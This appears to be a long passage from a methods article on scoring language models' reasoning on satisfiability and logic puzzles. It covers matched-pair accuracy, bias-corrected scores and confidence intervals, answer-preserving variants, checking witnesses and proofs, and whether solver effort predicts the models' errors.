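Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend reporting all four outcomes along with the difference. Others in their field had already used parts of this scheme. *Let the Trial Begin* (2025) reports the four outcomes but treats pair accuracy as the main one, and *VulInstruct* (2025) also subtracts the reversed pairs.

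### The case for pair accuracy

Zhang, Chen and Chen prefer pair accuracy partly because guessing earns a mean accuracy of 0.5, which a reader could mistake for half the ability to reason. Pair accuracy also gives no credit to a model that always answers "satisfiable". It is never negative, and it is defined even when the Matthews correlation isn't. In their experiments, it fell smoothly as the formulas grew and ranked reasoning models above the others.

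The low scores need a more cautious reading, though. With 25 or more variables, every model except GPT-5 had a mean accuracy of around 0.5, so J was around zero and these models must have reversed about as many pairs as they got right. The reasoning models' higher pair accuracy may only mean that they gave the two problems in a pair different verdicts more often. Some may have had a little ability, since a mean accuracy of 0.55 would give a J of 0.10, but 70 pairs are too few to establish such a small difference.

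GPT-5's pair accuracy of 0.79 at 25 variables doesn't have this problem, because J would be 0.57 even if the model reversed every pair it didn't get right. The Matthews correlation also supports the differences between models on 2-SAT, since it was high for GPT-5 and DeepSeek's reasoning model and near zero for Claude Opus 4.

On matched pairs, a negative Matthews correlation means that the model reversed more pairs than it got right, although Zhang, Chen and Chen find negative values hard to interpret. A model with no ability will often get a negative value by chance. Pair accuracy doesn't show this because it can't go below zero.

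They also take a gap between accuracy and pair accuracy as evidence that accuracy overstates reasoning, but a gap would also appear if a model's errors on the two members of a pair were unrelated. On pairs of graph-colouring problems, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 0.77 and a pair accuracy of 0.60. Its accuracies on the two labels were about 0.76 and 0.78, so unrelated errors would give a pair accuracy of about 0.59.

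Pair accuracy is still the right measure of how often a model gets both members right. Two models with the same J can have different pair accuracies. If one model is right on 80% of each label and another is right on 100% of one label and 60% of the other, J is 0.6 for both. The second model's pair accuracy must be 0.6, while the first's can be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8.

### Signal detection theory

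J fully removes bias only if a model either solves a problem or guesses. A model might instead have weak evidence about every formula and answer "satisfiable" when that evidence passes a threshold. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, describes this situation. It assumes that the evidence follows one bell curve for satisfiable formulas and another for unsatisfiable ones. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′:

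d′ = *z*(*s*) − *z*(1 − *u*)

Here *z*(*x*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *x* of the area to its left. Any guesser whose verdicts vary has a d′ of zero, because *s* equals 1 − *u*.

Changing the threshold changes J but not d′. Suppose d′ is 1. If the threshold is halfway between the curves, *s* and *u* are both 0.69 and J is 0.38. If the threshold is much lower, so that the model calls nearly everything satisfiable, *s* is 0.98, *u* is 0.16 and J is only 0.14, which is lower than the model could achieve with a better threshold.

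Some evidence suggests that language models behave this way. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested changes designed to bias models' judgments. The threshold shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons, while d′ shifted reliably in only three.

d′ becomes infinite if a model is perfect on one label, like the last predictor in the table. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses a standard correction that avoids shares of exactly 0 and 1. For the predictor in the table, the usual version of this correction makes d′ about 2.7 with 70 pairs and 3.4 with 700, so the result depends on the size of the test. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when accuracy on one label stays at its maximum, d′ and the threshold both depend only on errors on the other label, so they can't separate ability from bias. Many models had this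 pattern on the smallest 3-SAT formulas.

The simple formula for d′ also assumes that the two bell curves have equal widths, which may not be true. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found unequal widths in all 42 conditions of an experiment in which three small models answered factual questions. The widths may be equal for logic problems, but one verdict per formula isn't enough to check. J is therefore the safer main score, and d′ is mainly useful for comparing models with very different biases.

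### Sampling error

The members of a pair are related, so calculations of sampling error should treat each pair as one observation. One common method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test results with replacement and measures how much the score varies. Here it should draw whole pairs rather than individual items.

Drawing formulas individually rather than in whole pairs can overstate the error. A model that always gives both members of a pair the same verdict gets exactly one right in every pair, so its mean accuracy is 50% in any sample of whole pairs. Drawing 140 formulas individually from 70 such pairs would give an estimated error of about 8 percentage points in either direction.

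For J, each pair contributes 1 if both verdicts are right, −1 if they are reversed, and 0 otherwise. With *M* pairs, the standard error is therefore

√((share right + share reversed − J²) / *M*)

For Claude Opus 4.8 in the security test, this gives a 95% margin of about 0.026 around its J of 0.158. Treating its two verdicts as independent would give 0.042.

In other cases, ignoring groups makes the error look too small. Baygin and colleagues constructed an example with 700 measurements from ten people. The 95% interval for accuracy was 0.83–0.88 when they treated the measurements as independent and 0.68–0.92 when they resampled people. Similarly, if a benchmark presents each pair in several wordings, all wordings of a pair should stay together during resampling.

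The bootstrap is less reliable for small tests. Arawjo (2026) simulated tests with 15 to 100 items in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* and found that most bootstrap intervals were too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) report the same problem in *Position* and recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval for a single proportion.

Pair accuracy is a single proportion, so the Wilson interval works for it. If *p* is the observed proportion and *n* the number of pairs, the interval is

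(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96 for 95%. GPT-5's 0.79 corresponds to 55 of 70 pairs, so the formula gives (0.813 ± 0.100)/1.055, which is the range of 0.68 to 0.87 quoted earlier.

J is the share of satisfiable members that the model calls satisfiable minus the share of unsatisfiable members that it calls satisfiable. For a difference between two proportions measured on the same pairs, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adjusts the standard error above for small samples. If a model gets 14 of 70 pairs right and reverses 7, J is 0.10 and the interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.23. Because the interval includes 0, this result would not rule out guessing, even though the model got twice as many pairs right as it reversed.

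To compare two models, researchers should test both on the same matched pairs and calculate an interval for the difference in their scores. Cichoń and Dmitruk did this for models next to each other in their rankings by pair accuracy, and could separate the two models in only 3 of 36 comparisons.

### Unanswered items

In the extra run at 50 variables, GPT-5 had a pair accuracy of 0.35, but Zhang, Chen and Chen report that only about 20% of its runs finished. If they had counted unfinished pairs as wrong, the score couldn't have been above about 0.20, so the 0.35 must cover only finished pairs.

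Assuming that 20% of the pairs were complete, GPT-5 got both members right in about 7% of all pairs. If it had solved every unfinished pair given more time, the figure would be 87%. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the unfinished pairs, which were probably harder than the others. The sampling error is also large. If 14 of 70 pairs were complete and GPT-5 got both members right in five of them, the 95% interval for its success rate on complete pairs would be 0.16 to 0.61, which includes the 0.25 expected from a fair coin.

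The main score should count a pair as right only if the model answers both members correctly within the test's limits. Alongside it, reports should give the score on finished pairs and the share of unanswered items for each label. In one experiment by Jiang and Zhai, Qwen3.5-27B could use up to 24,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem. Of the answers it finished, 100.0% were right on the original problems and 99.6% on reworded ones. Counting unfinished answers as wrong lowered these figures to 87.0% and 79.1%.

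An unanswered item shouldn't count towards the reversed pairs, however, because it isn't a wrong verdict. Counting missing answers as wrong would break the correction for guessing. A guesser that answers only 80% of items would then have *s* + *u* − 1 = −0.2. Subtracting only the pairs with two wrong verdicts still gives this guesser zero on average.

Using another language model to fill in missing verdicts is risky. Cichoń and Dmitruk used Grok 4.3 to extract verdicts from other models' outputs, and it returned "not vulnerable" for all 86 empty outputs. Raising the output limit is safer where the budget allows. GPT-5.2 gave no verdict on 19.3% of its attempts with a limit of 1,024 tokens, 0.6% with 4,096 and none with 32,768.

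## What other checks show that an answer was worked out?

Matched pairs test whether a model notices a change that affects the answer, but not whether it ignores changes that don't, such as renamed variables or reordered clauses. To test that, designers use answer-preserving variants, in which a problem is reworded, reordered or given new names but keeps its label. Matched pairs also require only a verdict on each problem, so random guessing gets both answers right in a quarter of pairs on average. Requiring a witness as well makes a correct guess much less likely.

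Variants can't replace matched pairs, because many shortcuts give the same answer to every variant. A program that always prints "satisfiable" is perfectly consistent, and so is one that decides by counting rules or clauses, since rewording a problem doesn't change the count. Both programs fail on every matched pair whose members have equal counts.

### Two wordings of the same problem

The most detailed study of variants uses Jiang and Zhai's problems about people standing in a line. Their generator draws a random order, writes one statement about each pair of neighbours and shuffles the statements. Each problem asks a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends, and the correct answer is yes in half of the problems. The problems come in nine sizes, doubling from 4 people to 1,024, with 200 problems at each size.

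Every problem also has a reworded version. The generator makes it by reversing some statements, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffling the names and statements again. A model's two answers can both be right, both be wrong, or differ, in which case exactly one is right. Mean accuracy is the share of problems with both answers right plus half the share with only one right.

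The baseline differs from the one for matched pairs because both versions of a problem have the same label. A model that always answers yes gets both versions right in half of the problems and both wrong in the other half, so it can reach a both-right share of 50% without working out any answers. Subtracting the both-wrong share corrects for this, since the difference averages zero for any guesser when the labels are evenly split.

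The table gives results in percent over all nine sizes. The Qwen models ran with reasoning mode off, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini ran at minimal reasoning effort.

| Model | Original wording | Reworded | Both right | Both wrong | One right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1 | 89.8 | 85.4 | 2.5 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5 | 94.1 | 87.1 | 83.6 | 2.1 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4 | 72.9 | 63.2 | 8.9 | 27.9 |
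| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9 | 71.4 | 59.9 | 12.6 | 27.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0 | 72.0 | 54.6 | 12.6 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 24.1 | 42.7 |

Following individual problems can reveal effects of wording that don't show up in overall accuracy. GPT-5-mini got 278 problems right only in the original wording and 314 right only in the reworded version. These changes nearly cancelled out, so its accuracy hardly differed between the two wordings.

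The averages also don't show how much the models declined as the line grew. GPT-4.1 got both versions right 97.0% of the time with 4 people, but only 56.8% of the time with 1,024. In the 1,024-person cases, it got exactly one right 32.7% of the time and both wrong 10.5% of the time. It could still do much of the task at that length, because it got both wrong far less than 50% of the time, even though 56.8% is close to what always answering yes would score.

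Reshuffling the statements alone changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Reversing every statement as well lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 9.1 points and GPT-5's by another 11.2.

### When consistency means nothing

In a second test, Jiang and Zhai used problems with facts and if-then rules, much like the SimpleLogic problems but with made-up words. They worded each problem's rules in two ways, as "If a and b, then c" and as "c holds whenever a and b hold". With 8 rules, GPT-4.1 got both versions right in 55.0% of problems and both wrong in 19.5%, so its two answers agreed 74.5% of the time. With 128 rules, its answers agreed 88.0% of the time, but it got both versions right in 44.0% of problems and both wrong in another 44.0%. The model had become more consistent but no longer showed any measurable ability to solve the problems, most likely because it gave the same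 verdict nearly every time.

Disagreement can also mislead, because models usually pick their words partly at random and may change an answer even when they get the same prompt twice. In the test with rules, the researchers didn't measure how often this happened, so some of the one-right share may be due to chance rather than wording.

### The effect of vocabulary

The ordering problems can be posed equally well in other words. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 81.4% to 86.2%. The change in wording therefore reversed the ranking of the two models.

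Part of GPT-4.1's drop was verdict bias. It answered yes to 78% of the original left/right problems, although yes was correct for only half. It scored higher, at 83.8%, on the reworded versions, where some statements used the opposite word. The original wording seems to have made it more likely to answer yes.

The researchers tried 31 vocabularies on the Qwen models. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 79.6% with words for positions in a line and 87.2% with comparisons like "older than". It scored 87.1% with an invented comparison, "more zorbic than", so unfamiliar words weren't necessarily a problem. Invented directions were much harder. With "vorpward of" and "morpward of", accuracy on the reworded version was 54.6%, even though the prompt explained that the two words were opposites.

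### More reasoning, and a longer line

Most of these failures disappeared when a newer model could reason before answering. The table shows GPT-5.4's results, in percent, at four levels of reasoning effort.

| Effort | Original, 4–1,024 people | Reworded | Same answer to both | Original, 2,048 people | Reworded | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 79.2 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 60.5 |
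| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 64.5 | 53.0 | 82.5 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 85.0 | 61.5 | 68.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 | 67.0 |

At high effort, GPT-5.4 was almost perfect up to 1,024 people. At 2,048, it still got 94.0% of the original problems right but only 65.0% of the reworded ones, and no answer reached the output limit. At low effort, it was again consistent without showing much ability. It gave the same answer to both versions 82.5% of the time, but got only 64.5% of the original problems and 53.0% of the reworded ones right.

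The rewording also changed at 2,048 people, so the length of the line isn't the only possible cause. Up to 1,024 people, the reversed statements all concerned one end of the line. At 2,048, the generator reversed each statement with probability 1/2, which spread the reversed statements along the whole line. Jiang and Zhai compared the two methods on shorter lines. Spreading out the reversed statements lowered accuracy on the reworded version in 43 of 50 combinations of model and vocabulary. It also lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy without reasoning from 82.6% to 74.9%. The near-perfect scores up to 1,024 people may therefore be slightly higher than they would have been with the reversed statements spread out.

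They also don't rule out the shortcut of reading a single statement about a person at one end. Rewording the statement would catch a model that only checked whether the person's name came first, because that model would fail when "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy". But a model that understood both phrases could still use the shortcut. One remedy would be to ask about two people in the middle who aren't neighbours, because each has someone in front and someone behind, and no single statement could then give the answer.

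### Renaming and reordering formulas

A generator can produce variants of a logical formula without changing any wording. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) did this with pigeonhole formulas, as part of a wider study of whether problems that are hard for solvers are also hard for language models. A pigeonhole formula states that n pigeons fit into n − 1 holes with no two sharing a hole. It has one variable for each pair of pigeon and hole and is always unsatisfiable.

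Verma took five such formulas, with 3 to 7 holes, in their standard order. For each, a program made 15 variants by renumbering the variables and shuffling the clauses and the literals within them. The label can't change, because renumbering the variables in any solution to one version would give a solution to the other.

Llama 3.3 70B correctly called all five standard formulas unsatisfiable but gave the right verdict on only 6.7% of the variants. Llama 4 Maverick was wrong on all five standard formulas and on all the variants except a third of those with 3 holes, so the small change in its accuracy is not a sign of better reasoning.

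The obvious explanation for Llama 3.3's fall is that it had recognised a famous formula by its layout. To test this, Verma made satisfiable formulas that resembled pigeonhole formulas. Llama 3.3 wrongly called 18.8% of them unsatisfiable, compared with 2.1% of random satisfiable formulas of the same size and density. The difference was in the expected direction but smaller than the 25 points Verma had set in advance as evidence of recognition. I think recognition is still the most likely reason for at least some of the fall. With just five base formulas and no evidence beyond verdicts, the experiment shows only that the model's answers depended heavily on details that don't affect the logic.

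Reordering can also help. Es-sebbani and colleagues compared models' performance on 2-SAT formulas with the clauses in the order their generators wrote them and in random order, and found a significant difference in every family. In the free-variable family, the models did better after shuffling. The researchers suggest that groups of related clauses had led the models to commit early to a wrong reading of the structure, and that shuffling broke up these groups. Moving only the bridge clause made no detectable difference, so the arrangement of the whole list may matter more.

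Writing each clause as a short passage of fiction had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by about 25 points compared with a fixed template. Detective stories were the hardest and heist stories the easiest. Es-sebbani and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to how hard it is to extract the clauses from the text. A variant can keep the same answer and still add work, so a lower score on stories doesn't by itself show that the model reasons badly once it has the clauses.

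Notation can affect accuracy even without extra text. *SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented every formula in mathematical notation, in the number format that solvers read, and as two kinds of story about children and cookies. All the models did best with mathematical notation. When the models had to find a satisfying assignment, switching to the solver format lowered accuracy by 9 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 10 for QwQ-32B, although the format is compact and has no distracting detail. These two models often tried to reason directly with the rows of numbers and misread the clauses. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini was fairly stable across the four formats.

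### Getting it right every time

Repeating a question checks for random slips. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines repeated tries with close variants of each question. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, grouped into families of four variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. They reached 100% when one success in several tries was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

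GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

Random errors could produce a gap of this kind even if the model isn't sensitive to wording. A model that slips at random on 3% of its answers will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. To find out whether wording matters, a researcher would have to compare how often answers change between variants with how often they change when the same prompt is repeated. The variants in this test may also change the objects or layout of a picture, so they are looser than strict answer-preserving variants. Of the wrong answers, 73% were on visual perception, so the results reflect general reliability more than logic.

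### Asking for the assignment

Even across many variants, a model only has to choose between two words to give each verdict, but to give a witness it must assign a value to every variable. The table covers satisfiable formulas in the 2-SAT benchmark by Es-sebbani and colleagues. For three of the seven models, it gives the percentage of prompts with a correct verdict and the percentage with a correct witness.

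| Formulas | GPT-OSS-120B: verdict | witness | Qwen3-Next: verdict | witness | Llama 3.3 70B: verdict | witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free variables, 10 clauses | 100.0 | 83.3 | 100.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 1.7 |
| Free variables, 20 clauses | 100.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 63.3 | 96.7 | 0.0 |
| Free variables, 50 clauses | 100.0 | 8.3 | 98.3 | 8.3 | 93.3 | 0.0 |
| Backbone, 100 clauses | 100.0 | 83.3 | 98.3 | 73.3 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
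| Bridge, 100 clauses | 100.0 | 53.3 | 91.7 | 23.3 | 100.0 | 1.7 |
| Bridge, 200 clauses | 73.3 | 23.3 | 93.3 | 16.7 | 98.3 | 0.0 |

Llama 3.3 produced no valid witnesses for bridge formulas with 200 clauses, although it would rank best of the three models on them if judged by verdicts alone. It also called 88.3% of the unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable, so its verdicts on satisfiable ones are little evidence that it worked out the answers.

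Witnesses are hard to guess. A free-variable formula with 50 clauses has 25 bound variables, and a random value for each is right half the time, so a random assignment satisfies the formula about once in 33 million attempts. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next produced valid witnesses 8.3% of the time, which must have taken some kind of solving. With only 10 clauses, a random assignment succeeds 3.1% of the time, and Llama 3.3 did no better than that.

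A missing witness is weaker evidence than a valid one. One wrong value among dozens makes an assignment invalid, so a model that fails the check may still have found nearly all of it. A model could also have a sound reason for its verdict without working out the values. In a free-variable formula, for example, it might notice that every pair of clauses only ties one variable to a free one, which cannot cause a contradiction. The low witness scores therefore show that many correct verdicts lack support, but not that all of them were guesses.

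### Why "unsatisfiable" is harder to check

A satisfying assignment for a formula with 100 variables is a list of 100 values, however hard it was to find. To show that a formula is unsatisfiable, a model has to rule out every assignment, and even the shortest proof may be very long.

Many solvers' arguments can be written in a proof system called resolution. One step takes a clause containing a variable and another containing its negation, and combines everything else in the two clauses into a new one. Any assignment that satisfies the first two clauses must satisfy the new one. A proof of unsatisfiability ends with a clause that has no literals left, which nothing can satisfy. The four-clause formula from the first section needs three steps:

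1. (not a or b) and (not b or not a) give (not a).
2. (a or c) and (not c or a) give (a).
3. (not a) and (a) give the empty clause.

Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the number of steps needed in a resolution proof for pigeonhole formulas grows exponentially with the number of holes. In ordinary mathematics, the proof is one line stating that there are more pigeons than holes. The length therefore depends on the proof system, and a model might give a good reason that a checker for resolution proofs couldn't accept.

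2-SAT is an exception, because the loop of arrows in an unsatisfiable formula's implication graph is a short proof. A program only has to check that each arrow comes from a clause and that the loop contains some variable and its negation. Es-sebbani and colleagues scored unsatisfiable formulas on the verdict alone, but their benchmark could later require the loop, which would make the two labels equally hard to guess.

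### Grading explanations with another model

For general formulas, a language model can judge the explanation. *SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turned formulas into 2,100 story puzzles and asked models for an assignment if the puzzle was satisfiable, or an explanation if it wasn't. GPT-4o then judged the reasoning behind correct verdicts. For satisfiable puzzles, it extracted the assignment and checked every clause. For unsatisfiable ones, it compared the explanation with a minimal unsatisfiable subset that a solver had found.

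The table gives the percentage of puzzles with a correct verdict, and with both a correct verdict and reasoning that GPT-4o accepted.

| Model | Satisfiable: verdict | with reasoning | Unsatisfiable: verdict | with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 95.0 | 73.2 | 83.6 | 74.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.5 | 70.3 | 90.3 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.1 | 63.3 | 85.0 | 71.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.0 | 46.1 | 66.4 | 61.1 |
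| QwQ-32B | 76.9 | 51.9 | 60.7 | 52.4 |

These models date from late 2024 and early 2025. All five models' scores fell more on satisfiable puzzles than on unsatisfiable ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest difference, dropping 36.9 points on satisfiable puzzles and 5.3 on unsatisfiable ones. Wei and colleagues conclude that models tended to answer "satisfiable" without having found a valid assignment.

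Their conclusion fits the 2-SAT results, but the two drops aren't directly comparable. An assignment has to satisfy every clause, whereas an explanation only had to reflect the cause of the contradiction, as judged by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's instructions even mention explanations that follow one particular assignment to a contradiction, although one failed assignment doesn't rule out the others. This more lenient standard could partly explain why the drop was smaller on unsatisfiable puzzles.

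In a check of 100 examples, people agreed with 93% of GPT-4o's judgments. Its main error was to miss part of an assignment and reject sound reasoning, which would make the drop on satisfiable puzzles look larger than it was.

### Asking where the contradiction is

Zhao and colleagues avoid judging explanations by setting tasks whose answers a program can check. They used 140 pairs of similar formulas, one satisfiable and one not, with 3 to 16 variables and four clauses per variable. A verdict counts only if the model gets both formulas right. For the satisfiable formula, the model must also find an assignment. For the unsatisfiable one, it has three further tasks:

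- Find an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible.
- Find a minimal unsatisfiable subset.
- Find a minimal correction subset, a group of clauses whose removal makes the formula satisfiable, with no clause removed needlessly.

The model answers with a string of zeros and ones, one digit per variable or clause, and any correct solution counts. A formula with 64 clauses has 2^64 possible groups of clauses, so guessing a correct group is much harder than guessing a verdict.

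The best overall score was o3-mini's 56%, followed by 42% for DeepSeek-R1 and 40% for QwQ-32B. Models generally did best on verdicts and assignments and worst on the two kinds of subset. On the most complex problems, they often invented a solver run or a simplified argument instead of working through the clauses. On the subset tasks, o3-mini's answers became shorter as the problems became harder.

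The program still has to confirm that the clauses in an unsatisfiable subset contradict each other, because the subset alone isn't a complete proof. A solver can do this almost instantly at these sizes. The task is stricter than necessary, because a model that found a real contradiction but included one unneeded clause would fail. Low scores therefore don't mean that the models couldn't tell that the formulas were unsatisfiable.

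### Reading the written reasoning

*The Tell-Tale Trace* counts a "satisfiable" answer only if the model gives an assignment that passes a solver's check. It counts an "unsatisfiable" answer on the verdict alone and doesn't treat the model's argument as a proof. This rule removes the advantage of always answering "satisfiable", but a model that can't find an assignment can still score by answering "unsatisfiable". Testing both members of matched pairs would expose a model that did this.

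For the unsatisfiable cases, the researchers used a program to sort the sentences of each model's written reasoning by function, such as proposing an assignment, checking a clause or looking for a contradiction. When Llama and OLMo models wrongly answered "satisfiable", they had spent more of their reasoning checking possible assignments and less deriving contradictions.

Over the whole text, this pattern separated wrong answers from right ones fairly well, even without features that gave away the answer. The probability that a randomly chosen wrong text scored higher than a randomly chosen right one was 0.80–0.91 for the three models, compared with 0.5 by chance. When the researchers used only the sentences before the final answer, this probability fell to 0.51–0.57, so the reasoning up to that point revealed little about whether the answer would be right.

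The researchers then tried to change the model's procedure. Llama3-70B had correctly answered 13.3% of a set of unsatisfiable formulas. When asked to try again carefully, it got 10.0% right. When a prompt told it to split the problem into cases, work out what each case forced and look for contradictions, it got 85.0% right and corrected 44 of its 52 wrong answers. The researchers point out that this prompt was also longer and more detailed than the request to try again, and that they chose the formulas using the solver's labels.

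However, all the formulas in this experiment were unsatisfiable, so a prompt that only made the model more inclined to answer "unsatisfiable" would also have raised its score. The model wrote more about contradictions after the new prompt, but the prompt had told it to look for them. Running the same prompt on the satisfiable partners of these formulas would distinguish the two explanations, because a model that was only more inclined to answer "unsatisfiable" would reject formulas that have a solution.

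## Does a difficulty setting measure difficulty for a language model?

A drop in accuracy at a higher difficulty setting shows that the problems have become too hard for the model to reason through only if two assumptions hold. The setting must make problems harder for the model, not just for a solver, and the model must have enough room to write out its answer. Experiments with satisfiability problems and puzzles cast doubt on both assumptions.

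### The case for inherent hardness

In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) argue that models fail where problems are inherently hard. They generated random 3-SAT formulas with 3 to 10 variables, at densities from 1 to 11, and turned each formula into a puzzle about ordering food, in which each clause describes one person's tastes. For example, someone who likes nachos and ratatouille but dislikes pie is satisfied if the order includes nachos or ratatouille, or leaves out pie. The model had to list what to order and what to leave out so that everyone was satisfied, or return two empty lists if that was impossible.

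GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well at low and high densities, but their accuracy fell to about 10% at densities in between. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did better in this hard region than the others did in the easy ones. The other models' accuracy on satisfiable formulas also rose with the satisfiability ratio, the share of all assignments that satisfy the formula. R1's accuracy hardly depended on this ratio.

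Hazra and colleagues conclude that inherent hardness explains the failures better than size or depth. They think most models rely on statistical features that are largely missing in the hard region, while R1 has partly learned to search. R1's written reasoning included guesses, forced values and backtracking, but R1 sometimes overlooked a clause or stopped before trying every branch. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2025), an earlier workshop version of the paper, had concluded that language models were incapable of true reasoning.

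### What "hard" means with ten variables

Hazra and colleagues call a density hard if some random formulas at that density are satisfiable and others are not. For large formulas, the range of hard densities is narrow, and solvers take longest there. But a solver can finish any ten-variable formula almost instantly, because it has only 1,024 possible assignments.

The usual threshold of 4.26 doesn't apply to formulas this small either. With three variables, every clause must use all three, so there are only eight different clauses, and each rules out one of the eight assignments. A formula is therefore unsatisfiable only when it contains all eight clauses. With 13 random clauses, a density of 4.33, this happens only 14% of the time, and the labels don't split evenly until a density of about 6.5. In a test that mixes formulas with 3 to 10 variables, the hard region is therefore wide, and the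 chance that a formula of a given density is satisfiable depends on its number of variables.

The label mix could also produce much of the pattern. A program that makes one guess at an assignment when the formula is short and returns empty lists when it is long would do well at low densities, where many assignments work, and at high densities, where almost none do. It would do worse in between, even though it never searches. The satisfiability ratio is similarly ambiguous. It equals the probability that a random assignment works, so accuracy would rise with it even if a model only guessed.

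Hazra and colleagues accept part of this explanation, suggesting that models may associate long formulas with unsatisfiability and that success in the easy regions may be pattern matching. The drop in accuracy therefore shows where some shortcuts stop working, but it doesn't show that failures depend on how much search a problem needs. Formula length can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy recovers at high densities, where formulas are longest.

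The 10% figure also suggests verdict bias. If half the formulas at some density are unsatisfiable, a model that always returned empty lists would score 50%. One that scores 10% at that density must fail on at least 80% of the unsatisfiable formulas, either by proposing an assignment that doesn't work or by giving no usable answer.

### Parity puzzles on two kinds of graph

Designers still use size and density as difficulty settings. Wei and colleagues controlled the difficulty of their story puzzles by changing the number of clauses. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) treats clause density as a key measure of complexity for its satisfiability problems. To test whether solver effort predicts model failures, a researcher has to vary that effort while keeping size and density nearly constant.

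Verma did this with Tseitin formulas, which encode parity puzzles on a graph. Each line in the graph is a variable, and each point has a rule that sets whether the number of true lines meeting there must be odd or even. Every line has two ends, so adding up these numbers across all the points includes each true line twice, and the total must be even. If an odd number of points have an "odd" rule, the total would have to be odd, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

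The smallest example is a triangle with lines *a*, *b* and *c* and an "odd" rule at each corner, which requires exactly one of the two lines meeting there to be true. If *a* is true, then *b* is false, so *c* is true and *a* must be false, which is a contradiction. Starting with *a* false leads to a contradiction in the same way.

Verma compared two kinds of graph. One is a ladder, with two long rails joined by rungs. A cut between two rungs crosses only two lines, so a solver can work from one end to the other and summarise everything it has passed in a parity rule about two variables.

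The other graph is an expander, meaning that any division of its points into two large groups cuts many lines. The intermediate parity rules then involve many variables. Common solvers work with clauses, and a parity rule about *k* variables takes 2^(*k* − 1) of them, or 4 for three variables and 512 for ten.

The two families have similar densities, about 2.67 for expanders and 2.4 to 2.6 for ladders. Verma measured solver effort by counting conflicts, the points where the solver Glucose reached a contradiction and had to backtrack. The table gives median conflicts and the ratio of the mean for expanders to the mean for ladders.

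| Variables (approximate) | Expander | Ladder | Random unsatisfiable, density 6 | Ratio of means, expander to ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28.5 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| 24 | 113 | 33 | 11 | 3.6 |
| 36 | 550 | 59 | 16.5 | 10.2 |
| 48 | 2,551 | 84 | 25.5 | 28.5 |
| 60 | 5,550 | 117 | 43.5 | 51.4 |

Five other solvers also needed more conflicts for expanders, at least 7 times as many at 36 or more variables. The dense random formulas were easier for Glucose than either Tseitin family, so density can be a poor guide to solver effort.

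The large difference in effort may not carry over to language models, because it comes partly from the solver's method. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that nothing in a Tseitin formula indicates that its many small clauses encode parity rules. But a model that recognised the rules could count the odd ones and use the same short argument to reject a formula built on either a ladder or an expander.

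### Solver effort did not predict the models' errors

Verma gave 243 formulas to Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3: 60 from each of four families, plus three pigeonhole formulas. The formulas were in the number format that solvers read, and the models had to give a verdict on each. The table shows accuracy in percent, with missing verdicts counted as wrong.

| Formulas | Label | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
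|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, density about 3 | Satisfiable | 92 | 100 | 38 |
| Expander | Unsatisfiable | 18 | 53 | 30 |
| Ladder | Unsatisfiable | 38 | 22 | 47 |
| Random, density about 6 | Unsatisfiable | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| Ladder minus expander (before rounding) | | +20 | −32 | +17 |

If solver effort predicted model errors, every model should have done better on ladders, but Llama 4 did much worse on them (p < 0.001). The average difference across all three models was only +1.7 points (p = 0.74) because large effects in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

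Comparing individual unsatisfiable formulas gave a similar result. Correct verdicts were slightly more common on formulas that Glucose needed more conflicts to solve (a correlation of 0.15), whereas the hardness theory predicts a negative correlation. The models did especially badly on dense random formulas, the easiest unsatisfiable family for Glucose.

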